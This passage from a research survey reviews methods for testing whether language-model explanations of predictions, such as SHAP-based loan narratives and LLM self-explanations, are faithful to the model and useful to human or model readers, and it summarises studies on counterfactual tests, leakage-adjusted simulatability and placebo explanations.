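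The check also detects errors that barely affect a comparison with human writing. When the researchers reversed the SHAP tables, rank agreement with the original tables fell to 6% or less. They also measured cosine similarity, which compares numerical summaries of two texts' meaning. The generated narratives' average similarity to the human ones fell by about 0.01 or less, from 0.92 or 0.93.

The writing models had restored some of the original signs. In the student performance data, they did this most often for past class failures, where the reversed sign is hard to justify.

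### Revising explanations until they agree

*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) turns the check into a feedback loop. One language model writes a narrative and another extracts its claims. A program then reports each mismatch, naming the feature and the type of error, and the first model rewrites the narrative. The experiments started from 100 narratives by an older DeepSeek model, 20 for each of five datasets.

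With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in both roles, the number of narratives with a detected error fell from 30 to 6 after one revision and to 3 after two. When five different models extracted the claims and voted on each one, only one faulty narrative remained. The feedback for that narrative flagged the value for the applicant's savings as wrong but did not give the correct one. With DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, 14 faulty narratives remained after the basic feedback, but only 5 remained when another model explained how to correct each error.

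He and Martens then added a model that suggested ways to make the narratives more coherent. With Claude, rank agreement fell from 0.905 to 0.860, and 28 narratives still had errors after two revisions. With Mistral Medium 3.1, rank agreement fell from 0.897 to 0.748. The coherence model sometimes suggested grouping similar features, which changed their order, or reversing a feature's effect to fit common sense. Sign agreement still rose slightly overall, so most of the damage was to the ranking. Even so, the experiment shows that edits meant to improve the flow of an explanation can make it less accurate. (The researchers had also tried scoring plausibility by perplexity, but in a pilot experiment it barely differed between the original and revised narratives.)

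These error counts depend on how well a model reads the narratives. For the same 100 starting narratives, rank agreement ranged from 0.83 to 0.92 depending on the run and which model extracted the ranks. Rank is hard to extract when a writer calls one feature's effect "slight" and another's "minor". In one narrative the features appeared in the right order, but the description of the last and least important one began with "most critically", and Claude recorded it as second.

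The loop uses the same extraction step to guide revisions and to count the remaining errors, so an error the extractor misses never appears in the results. He and Martens inspected only the narratives that failed the check, because they expected few errors in the passing narratives and considered checking them all impractical. They also started from the worst of four sets of narratives, which left more room for improvement.

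Musicco and colleagues built a similar system, XstrAI, for explanations of diabetes and stroke predictions. A reviewing model checks whether each draft matches the SHAP values and suits its audience. It rejected one draft, written for a patient, that listed hypertension and gender among the reasons for a positive prediction, although both had negative SHAP values.

The researchers measured agreement in two ways. A rule-based program looked for words such as "raises" and "lowers" near each feature's name, and GPT-5.4 mini extracted the claims from the whole text.

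| System | Sign agreement: fixed rules | Sign agreement: GPT-5.4 mini | Rank agreement: GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt to Gemma 4, no revision | 0.972 | 0.995 | 0.997 |
| Explingo | 0.075 | 0.999 | 0.871 |
| XstrAI for clinicians | 0.979 | 1.000 | 0.989 |
| XstrAI for data scientists | 0.892 | 1.000 | 0.988 |
| XstrAI for patients | 0.376 | 0.698 | 0.789 |

Explingo's sign agreement was either almost zero or almost perfect, depending on the extractor. Its short texts probably express direction in ways the rule-based extractor does not recognise. A reported agreement score therefore means little unless the extractor has been tested on the same style of writing.

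Texts written from a single prompt without revision already had almost every sign right, so the reviewing step had little to correct. XstrAI's patient texts did worst, and GPT-5.4 mini found lower sign agreement in them than in any other system's texts. Their lower rank agreement is partly deliberate, because the system moves features that a patient can change, such as body mass index, towards the front. That does not explain the lower sign agreement, and the published scores do not show whether these texts reverse directions or leave them unclear. Three language-model judges nevertheless ranked the texts first among 14 systems for patients.

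### Scoring the loan explanations by hand

The loan explanations that Cedro and Martens print are short enough to check without an extractor. All seven methods had the same SHAP values, with the loan's duration in place of its purpose. The value for credit amount is positive, and those for age, housing, duration and sex are negative. The scoring below is this report's own and again treats a positive value as a push towards bad risk.

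All seven texts present the features in the right order, so their rank agreement is perfect. (Duration and sex are tied after rounding, and one template leaves out sex.) Sign agreement is much worse in the four texts that a language model wrote in several sentences.

| Explanation | Right | Wrong | Unclear | Wrong if the sign convention were reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explingo Zero-Shot | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
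| Explingo Narratives | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| XAIstories | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| XAIstories Narratives | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Explingo Zero-Shot correctly lists the credit amount as increasing the risk, but it also lists the applicant's age, renting, the loan's duration and her sex as increasing it, although all four values are negative. A reader would wonder why the model predicted a good risk if all five features counted against her.

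Explingo Narratives gets the effects of credit amount and age right but wrongly describes renting and duration as raising the risk. It also says that her sex had "a small negative impact on the risk score", which could mean that her sex lowered the score or made it worse.

XAIstories wrongly presents the credit amount, the most important feature, as favourable. It also wrongly implies that her age counted against her, but correctly presents the duration as favourable. It doesn't make clear whether renting or her sex counted for or against her. XAIstories Narratives correctly presents the credit amount as a concern, but does the same for her age, renting and the duration.

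The last column shows that these errors do not come only from the choice of sign convention. Reversing the convention would reduce the errors in three of the texts, but every text would still contain some. Under either convention, the credit amount pushes the prediction in the opposite direction from the other four features, and none of these texts describes that pattern.

The three simpler texts avoid this problem by copying the signs. In the original Explingo text, the credit amount increases "the predicted value" and the other four features decrease it. All five directions are correct, but a reader has to guess what a higher value means. The templates' phrase "influence on the prediction" is also ambiguous, because their signs are all correct if "the prediction" means the model's numerical output and all wrong if it means the predicted label.

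XAIstories and XAIstories Narratives had the best average ranks on Cedro and Martens's twelve metrics of style. One applicant is too small a sample to estimate how often these methods make mistakes, but none of the twelve metrics would have detected the mistakes described above.

Readers may not detect them either. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI* (2025), Feustel, Rach and colleagues had an OpenAI model answer users' questions about credit and diabetes predictions. They reversed the usual scale for SHAP values so that positive bars pointed towards a good outcome. The OpenAI model sometimes assumed the usual direction despite instructions about it.

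AI experts rated the language model's answers 2.35 out of 5 on average for factual correctness, compared with 4.55 for answers from a template. Laypeople rated them 3.29 and 3.91 respectively, a smaller gap that could be due to chance (p = 0.09). They still tended to prefer the language model's answers. The comparison covered only five questions about SHAP values, and even the experts agreed only weakly with each other on correctness (alpha = 0.30).

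### Agreement with SHAP and agreement with the model

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues acknowledge that their scores measure faithfulness to the prediction model only if the SHAP table is itself faithful. Two SHAP programs that fill in unknown features differently may give opposite signs for the applicant's age. A narrative that matches one table will then contradict the other, and the agreement score cannot show which table is closer to the model.

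A developer with access to the credit model can test some claims directly, for example by changing the applicant's age and recalculating the prediction. This could reveal that an explanation is misleading, for instance if a change described as helpful makes no difference to the prediction. The result of such a test is not a SHAP value, however.

### Inserting a word into the question

A language model's explanation of its own answer has no such table, so researchers change the question and observe what happens to the answer and the explanation. Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, introduced a widely used version, the counterfactual test:

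1. The model answers a question.
2. A program inserts one or more words into the question, and the model answers again and explains its new answer.
3. If the answer has changed, the inserted words must have influenced it.
4. If the new explanation does not mention any of those words, the test counts it as unfaithful.

In one example, the model had to classify whether a description of a man in a black suit playing in a symphony implied "A tall person in a suit". Its answer was "neutral", meaning that the description neither implies nor rules out the statement, because not all men are tall. After the program changed the statement to "A tall person in a blue suit", the model's answer became "contradiction". This is sensible because the suit is black, but the explanation, "A man is not a tall person", did not mention the colour that had changed the answer.

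The researchers tested four systems based on the small language model T5. They tried up to 16 insertions per question from a trained editing model and up to 16 random adjectives or adverbs. The table gives the range across the four systems.

| Task | Questions where an insertion changed the answer | Share of those with an unfaithful explanation | Unfaithful explanations as a share of all questions |
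|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 61–67% | 49–58% | 31–37% |
| CoS-E (commonsense questions) | 57–67% | 82–88% | 49–59% |
| ComVE (which of two sentences defies common sense) | 58–63% | 74–84% | 43–52% |

Atanasova and colleagues stress that these percentages do not estimate how often the systems' ordinary explanations are unfaithful. The test covers only reasons the program inserted, and trying more insertions would probably expose more failures. The program also looks for the exact words, so it could miss a paraphrase, but a manual check of 800 cases found no paraphrases.

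A second test in the same paper checks whether the stated reasons are enough to produce the answer. For one "neutral" answer, the explanation was "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat". The researchers used the two halves of this explanation to ask the model whether "People are talking" implies "They are having a chat". The model said yes, which contradicts its own explanation.

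On e-SNLI, the researchers could build such questions for 39% to 45% of cases, and about a fifth of those led to a different answer. On ComVE, they could build them for every case, and the answer changed in 23% to 40% of cases. The method relies on explanations with a predictable form, and the researchers could not apply it to CoS-E.

### Measuring how far the answer moves

In *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024), Siegel, Heess and colleagues identified two flaws in the counterfactual test. A model that repeats the whole question as its explanation always mentions the inserted word, so it gets a perfect score without explaining anything. The test also measures only whether the top answer changes, so a rise in an answer's probability from 49% to 51% counts as important, but a rise from 1% to 49% counts as irrelevant.

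Their correlational counterfactual test first measures the total shift in the model's probabilities:

shift = ½ × (sum of the absolute changes in each answer's probability)

If an insertion moves the probabilities of "entailment", "neutral" and "contradiction" from 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 to 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the shift is ½ × (0 + 0.7 + 0.7), or 0.7. The score is the correlation, over many insertions, between the size of the shift and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word. It is positive if explanations mention influential words more often than unimportant ones. Repeating the whole question no longer raises the score, because the explanation then mentions every word regardless of its influence.

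Siegel and colleagues applied both tests to Llama 2, a family of models Meta released in 2023. The results below are for the largest version, which answered first and then explained its answer.

| Task | Unfaithful on the original test | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ECQA (commonsense questions) | 24.1% | 0.083 |
| e-SNLI | 29.3% | 0.411 |
| ComVE | 70.0% | 0.172 |

The ECQA explanations look the most faithful under the original test but the least faithful under the correlation. They are long and repeat much of the question, so they usually mention an inserted word whether or not it affected the answer. A change of style alone can therefore improve the score on the original test, a weakness it shares with word counts.

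The order of answer and explanation had no consistent effect. When the largest model explained before answering, the correlation fell to 0.304 on e-SNLI but rose to 0.238 on ComVE. Siegel and colleagues point out that their test does not address whether an answer depends at all on reasoning written before it.

The correlation still scores an explanation only on whether a word appears in it. In one example, the model has to judge whether four horses described as pulling a carriage are scrawny. Inserting "joyous" before "horses" shifted the probabilities by 0.7, and the new explanation was "The horses are joyous, so they are not scrawny." This counts as a successful mention, although being joyous is a poor reason to think a horse is not thin.

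Researchers have since adapted both tests:

- *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) keeps the original pass-or-fail rule but has a GPT model write 20 insertions for each question, so that they make sense in context.
- *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) correlates mentions with whether the answer changed, instead of with the size of the shift. This simpler score predicts most of the variation in the original correlation, and it does not require access to the model's probabilities.
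- *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) applies both tests to models that answer questions about images. It warns that the pass-or-fail score can be misleadingly high when few answers change.

The score in the last of these papers is 1 minus the share of all edits that change the answer but are not mentioned in the explanation. If 20 of 1,000 edits change the answer and the explanations mention none of those 20, the score is 0.98. The paper therefore also reports how often explanations mention the edits that change the answer, which is 0% in this example.

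### Comparing contributions and testing whole concepts

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, proposed estimating how much each input word contributed to the model's answer and how much it contributed to the wording of the explanation. The more alike the two sets of contributions are, the higher the score. The method does not require editing the question.

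Suppose "blue", "tall" and "suit" contribute 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 to an answer, but 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 to its explanation. The cosine similarity between the two sets is 0.46, whereas identical sets would score 1. The score is low because the explanation draws mainly on "tall", while the answer depended mainly on "blue".

This method does not look for particular words in the explanation, so it can handle paraphrases. But an explanation could draw on the right words and still misdescribe their effect. The contributions are also SHAP-style estimates, so there is the same uncertainty about whether they describe the model correctly.

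Single words are often too small a unit to test, since a question may convey a person's age or sex in several places. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton et al., 2025) tests whole concepts instead. A language model lists the concepts in a question and rewrites the question with one of them changed. Comparing the tested model's answers to the two versions gives an estimate of that concept's causal effect. The researchers then check whether the tested model's explanations cite concepts with large effects more often than those with small ones. The result depends on the rewriting model, which may miss a concept or change two at once.

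### Faithfulness or self-consistency

Parcalabescu and Frank object that many tests of faithfulness instead measure self-consistency, meaning whether a model's outputs fit together. The counterfactual test, for example, uses two answers and an explanation, all of which are outputs, so it provides no direct evidence about the computation that produced them.

A model could therefore pass without using any information about how it reached its answer. An unusual word such as "joyous" may influence the answer and also appear in the explanation simply because it stands out. The correlation would then be positive even if the model had just chosen the most noticeable word to mention.

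The objection applies even more clearly to a test in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026). The model answers a question using only its explanation as the source text. A second prompt is used to edit the explanation as little as possible so that it supports a different answer, and the model answers again. If its answer changes to match, the model is reading the explanation consistently, but it may still have reached its original answer in some other way.

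A developer can put more weight on a failed test than on a passed one. If inserting "blue" changes the answer, the word had an effect, and an explanation that leaves it out has omitted a cause. Atanasova and colleagues acknowledge one exception, because the insertion might have drawn the model's attention to other words, which the explanation could then correctly cite. They expect such cases to be rare but did not test this.

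## Whether the explanation helps a reader predict or decide

An explanation can match the model but not help its reader. To test usefulness, researchers give readers, who may be people or language models, a task and compare their results with and without the explanation. Most of these tests ask readers to predict the model's output, and some ask them to make a decision with the model's help.

### Predicting the model's output

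Forward simulatability is the gain in a reader's accuracy at predicting the model's output when the reader has the explanation as well as the input:

forward simulatability = accuracy with input and explanation − accuracy with input alone

Suppose a reader correctly predicts 60 of 100 loan decisions from the application forms alone, and 88 after also reading the explanations, a gain of 28 percentage points.

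Label leakage can produce such a gain by itself. Both of Cedro and Martens's accounts of the loan decision open by stating the prediction, so a reader could get a perfect score by copying the first sentence. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, proposed a correction. They count an explanation as leaking if the reader can predict the output from the explanation alone, without the input. They then calculate the gain separately for leaking and non-leaking cases and give the two results equal weight:

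leakage-adjusted score = ½ × (gain on leaking cases + gain on non-leaking cases)

The 28-point gain could have come from these invented results:

| | Cases | Right without explanation | Right with explanation | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 48 (60%) | 80 (100%) | +40 |
| Non-leaking | 20 | 12 (60%) | 8 (40%) | −20 |
| All | 100 | 60 (60%) | 88 (88%) | +28 |

The adjusted score is ½ × (40 − 20), or 10 points. The explanations that did not give away the answer misled the reader, but there were so few of them that the overall gain does not show it.

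Hase and colleagues used the small language model T5 as the reader. On commonsense questions, one system's explanations let T5 predict 92.3% of the outputs but had an adjusted score of −1.3. Human-written explanations let it predict 90.1% but had an adjusted score of 14.7. BLEU did not track the adjusted score. Two systems with almost the same BLEU (7.12 and 7.14) had adjusted scores of 3.8 and 10.3.

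Hase and colleagues stress that a leaking explanation is not necessarily bad, since a good reason often makes the answer obvious. By their test, about 85% of the human explanations of commonsense answers leaked, as did about 97% of those in e-SNLI. This is a problem for the adjusted score, because half of the e-SNLI result depends on the 3% or so of explanations that did not leak.

The researchers also collected 902 crowdworker ratings of explanations. The ratings did not correlate well with the adjusted score, and the best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation alone revealed the answer. A metric that agrees with human ratings may therefore partly reward label leakage.

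### Information beyond the answer

*REV* deals with leakage through its comparison with a vacuous explanation. For a question about where to keep mushrooms fresh, the vacuous sentence is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." One evaluation model reads only this sentence, while a second also reads the explanation. Each gives the answer a probability:

REV = log(probability with explanation and vacuous sentence) − log(probability with vacuous sentence alone)

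If the explanation raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.9, the score is ln(0.9/0.5), or 0.59. An explanation that adds nothing scores 0, and one that points to a different answer scores below 0.

On the ECQA commonsense questions, the vacuous sentences scored low on REV, as intended, but quite high on the leakage-adjusted score, so the adjustment does not fully remove the reward for restating an answer. REV also ranked four sources of explanations in the same order as human raters, while the leakage-adjusted score swapped two of them. Four sources are too few to show that REV agrees with people in general.

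A high REV score does not mean the answer is right. The reasoning of two older language models, GPT-3 and LaMDA, had similar average scores on commonsense questions (0.92 and 0.99), but GPT-3 answered 77% of the questions correctly and LaMDA 59%.

### Predicting answers to new questions

Leakage matters much less if the reader has to predict the model's answers to other questions. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, developed such a test and called the property it measures counterfactual simulatability. (The counterfactual edit tests of faithfulness also change the question, but they check whether the explanation mentions the change, not what a reader expects.)

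In one example, GPT-4 answered that it was hard to get a BLT sandwich in Casablanca because people there do not commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it gave the opposite answer. The explanation was coherent but misled the reader about how GPT-4 would answer.

The test has four steps:

1. Language models write several new questions that the explanation might help to answer.
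2. Readers decide what answer, if any, the explanation implies for each question. They may use common sense to fill gaps but must follow the explanation where it applies.
3. The researchers drop the questions for which the explanation implies no answer.
4. The model answers the remaining questions, and the researchers compare its answers with the readers' expectations.

Two scores come from the remaining questions:

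- precision = number of questions on which the model gives the expected answer / number of remaining questions
- generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of remaining questions

If readers can infer an answer to six of ten questions and the model gives the expected answer to five of those six, precision is 5/6, or 0.83. Broader explanations score higher on generality. For example, "Humans do not consume meat" applies to more varied questions than "Muslims do not consume pork". One measure of similarity between questions was BLEU, which is suitable here because generality is meant to capture how varied the questions are.

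On yes-or-no questions that require several facts, precision was 77% for GPT-3's explanations and between 81% and 84% for GPT-4's, compared with about 50% for random guessing. Whether the model gave its reasons before or after the answer made no clear difference. To check that the test could detect bad explanations, Chen and colleagues made the models justify answers they had not chosen, and precision fell from 83% to 38%.

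Human ratings of plausibility were almost unrelated to precision, with a rank correlation of 0.02, although the raters' scores correlated with each other at 0.38. Each correlation compared only four explanations for the same question, one from each combination of model and method, so the individual values are noisy, but averaging over many questions should have revealed any strong relationship. Chen and colleagues conclude that training a model to write explanations people like may not help people predict its behaviour.

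Precision does not show how well readers would have done without the explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore measure the share of errors that the explanation corrects:

normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

A rise from 70% to 80% gives a normalized gain of 0.10/0.30, or 0.33.

They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases. Most of the cases described a person, such as a patient or an employee, and the two cases in a pair differed in at most two features. Five language models acted as readers. Explanations from every tested model raised accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, with normalized gains from 11% to 37%.

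These results are good evidence that free-text reasons contain information about a model's behaviour, but much of that information does not come from the model's knowledge of itself. Most of the benefit remained when Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The normalized gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models and from 35.0% to 33.2% for the Gemma 3 models. It fell in all five families, which the researchers take as evidence of some self-knowledge.

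Hong and Roth compared attribution templates with free-text reasons. Chain-of-thought reasoning by Llama 3 raised the accuracy of predictions about Llama 3's own answers by 24.0 percentage points, and about other models' answers by 18.2 points on average. Reasons that Llama 3 wrote after answering raised accuracy by only 3.2 points.

Explanations can also mislead. In 5% to 15% of the cases that Mayne and colleagues tested, depending on the model, all five readers predicted wrongly after seeing the explanation. In one traffic dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car drive on and kill four men instead of swerving into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. A reader who believed that principle would have predicted that the car would also drive on when the researchers swapped the sexes, but GPT-5.2 chose to swerve and kill the men.

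A newer paper, *Would this change your answer?* (2026), found that explanations by two Qwen models did not help any of five language-model readers, the strongest of which was Claude Opus 4.8. After further training, the Qwen models' explanations helped weak readers but hurt strong ones, because their confident, specific claims were often wrong. The paper suggests that its results may be less favourable than Mayne and colleagues' because the tasks were different.

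### Language models in place of people

Most of these results depend on language models as readers, and a language model can predict another model's answer without using the explanation. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues tested this in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), using models that classify texts, for example by emotion or by a person's occupation. The classifier was wrong on half of the test cases, so a reader who always predicted the correct label would score 50%. Language models that saw only the text, the task and the class names scored above 70% on several datasets, so they must have made many of the same mistakes as the classifier. Adding explanations changed their predictions only slightly.

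Researchers can block this shortcut by replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_0", so that the reader has to learn what each label means. Poché and colleagues show that this brings back label leakage. They compared several methods that explain a class by listing related concepts, but a baseline that gave only the class's real name, such as "surgeon" for Class_0, scored highest, even though it contained no information about how the classifier worked. They recommend that every test of this kind include such a baseline and more cases that the classifier gets wrong. Their readers were language models with at most 15 billion parameters and did not use extended reasoning, so larger models may behave differently.

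People seem to benefit less from explanations than language models do. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict how GPT-4, described to them as a "robot", would answer a follow-up question. The participants predicted first without an explanation and then with one.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 61.4% | 63.4% |
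| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.21 | 4.38 |

Accuracy rose by 14 correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be due to chance. Confidence rose much more, though some of that may come from considering the same question twice. One participant reasoned that because the explanation had compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, GPT-4 would call police officers' work dangerous. Hong and Roth give this as an example of an explanation that persuades readers without helping them predict.

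In the same study, explanations improved a weaker language model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger one's by about 15. These figures are not directly comparable with those for people, because the averages include explanations by two other models and the language models could decline to guess. On the questions that people also answered, the language model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, while two random guessers would agree half the time. A large gain for a language model is therefore weak evidence that people would gain too.

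### Sixty energy forecasts

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether highly rated explanations are also useful. A model forecast a French household's weekly electricity consumption, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 each used SHAP values to explain 60 forecasts. In an earlier study, explanations from this kind of system had scored between 4.0 and 4.8 out of 5 for qualities such as plausibility and coherence.

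The same two language models then acted as readers and made 2,730 judgments across five tasks:

1. **Error size:** choose which of four ranges contains the forecast's percentage error.
2. **Placebo control:** do the same task with the real explanation, no explanation or a placebo, which was an explanation of a different week's forecast.
3. **Changed inputs:** predict whether the forecast would rise, fall or stay about the same after changes to its three most influential features.
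4. **Learning:** study five earlier weeks with or without explanations, then judge the error for a new week that has none.
5. **Reliability:** decide whether a forecast is reliable. For half of the cases, the researchers had altered the past consumption figures, making them too low in cold seasons and too high in warm ones.

| Task | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
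| Error size | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| Placebo control | 45.0% | 47.9% (placebo: 45.8%) |
| Changed inputs | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Learning | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Reliability, normal inputs | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Reliability, altered inputs | 30.0% | 15.0% |

None of the differences in the first four tasks was statistically significant, but this does not show that explanations had no benefit. Accuracy was slightly higher with the explanation in three of the four, and the 95% confidence intervals are wide. For error size, the interval runs from a 53% reduction in the odds of a right answer to a 48% increase, and for changed inputs, from a 21% reduction to a 137% increase.

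The error-size question was also a poor test of usefulness. Lukassen and colleagues call the first task forward simulatability, but the reader already sees the forecast and has to judge how wrong it is. For 29 of the 60 forecasts, the error was between 5% and 15%, so a reader who always chose that range would have been right 48% of the time. Readers did no better than this in any condition of the first two tasks. If they could not judge the error even with all the data, better prose might not have helped.

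The readers, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, also differed from the people such explanations are meant for. In both conditions they had the SHAP values, which they can interpret directly, so the prose mostly repeated information they already had. Someone who cannot read a SHAP table might gain more from the prose. Lukassen and colleagues point out that fluent writing could also sway people more easily, and that only a study with human readers can settle the question.

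The placebo raised confidence about as much as the real explanation. Average confidence was 3.81 out of 5 without an explanation, 3.95 with the real one and 3.90 with the placebo. The rise was significant for the real explanation (p = 0.002) and borderline for the placebo (p = 0.051), and the difference between the two was not significant (p = 0.12). This suggests that the presence of an explanation matters more than its content. However, the effects are small, and real explanations did not significantly raise confidence in the equivalent comparison in the first task (p = 0.62).

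The clearest effect came from the altered inputs, where explanations reduced the detection of unreliable forecasts from 30% to 15%. The explanations described the SHAP values for the altered figures as if they made sense, and did not mention that the figures were unusual for the season. An explanation can therefore be faithful to the forecasting model and still lead readers to trust a forecast they should doubt.

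The readers also rejected fewer of the normal forecasts when they had an explanation (1.7%, down from 5%). For both kinds of forecast, the odds that a reader judged it "unreliable" fell to about a third. Cai and colleagues' measure of discrimination for JUPE, when applied to these percentages, is 1.12 without explanations and 1.09 with them. As in JUPE, explanations made the readers more accepting but hardly changed their ability to tell good cases from bad ones. The greater acceptance could still do harm, because a missed warning may be worse than a false alarm.

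### Decisions by people

Experiments with people have found a similar effect. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in earlier studies where explanations had improved people's decisions, the AI system was usually much more accurate than its users. In one study on fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with help, but the AI system alone was right 87% of the time. In such cases, explanations can improve accuracy merely by persuading people to follow the system more often.

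Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which people and the AI system were about equally accurate. The 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. Some saw only the system's recommendation and confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which highlighted words in the reviews or gave written reasons for an LSAT answer.

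People working with the system did better than either people or the system alone, but explanations did not significantly improve on showing the system's confidence. Explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether it was right or wrong, so accuracy often rose when the recommendation was right and fell when it was wrong. Explaining a second possible answer whenever the system was unsure may have reduced misplaced trust slightly, but it did not significantly improve decisions.

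Lukassen and colleagues cite two 2025 papers by Shymanski, Brue and Sen, in which users found placebo explanations as satisfying as explanations they could act on. A satisfaction survey could therefore give the same result for an informative explanation and an empty one.

The right test also depends on the reader's purpose. Bansal and colleagues note that asking people to guess a model's output can lead to different conclusions from asking them to make the actual decision. A loan applicant who wants to know whether a smaller loan would change the result needs to predict the model's output, while a loan officer who can overrule the model needs to recognise when it is wrong. An explanation that helps the applicant might make the officer trust the model too much.

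### The cost of testing readers

Testing explanations on human readers takes far more work than computing surface statistics. To check whether T5 was a fair substitute for a person, Hase and colleagues did the reader's task themselves and gave 1,800 responses, which covered less than 1% of their data. In Chen and colleagues' test, three people judge up to ten new questions for each explanation. Applying it to all 1,260 texts in Cedro and Martens's benchmark would take up to 37,800 judgments.

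A developer can compare two systems by testing a random sample of texts rather than every text. Detecting a smaller improvement requires a larger sample. By a standard calculation, an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 60% to 70% requires about 350 independent answers in each group, while a rise from 60% to 65% requires about 1,470. Lukassen and colleagues had between 110 and 240 judgments in each condition, many of them about the same forecasts, so they could have missed a modest improvement.

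Using language models as readers saves people's time, but the models' results need checking against people's on at least part of the sample. A sound test also needs one group that sees no explanations and another that sees placebo explanations. Three groups of 350 answers each make 1,050 answers, or about 18 hours of reading at one minute per answer. A developer could do that before releasing a system, though probably not after every change to a prompt.
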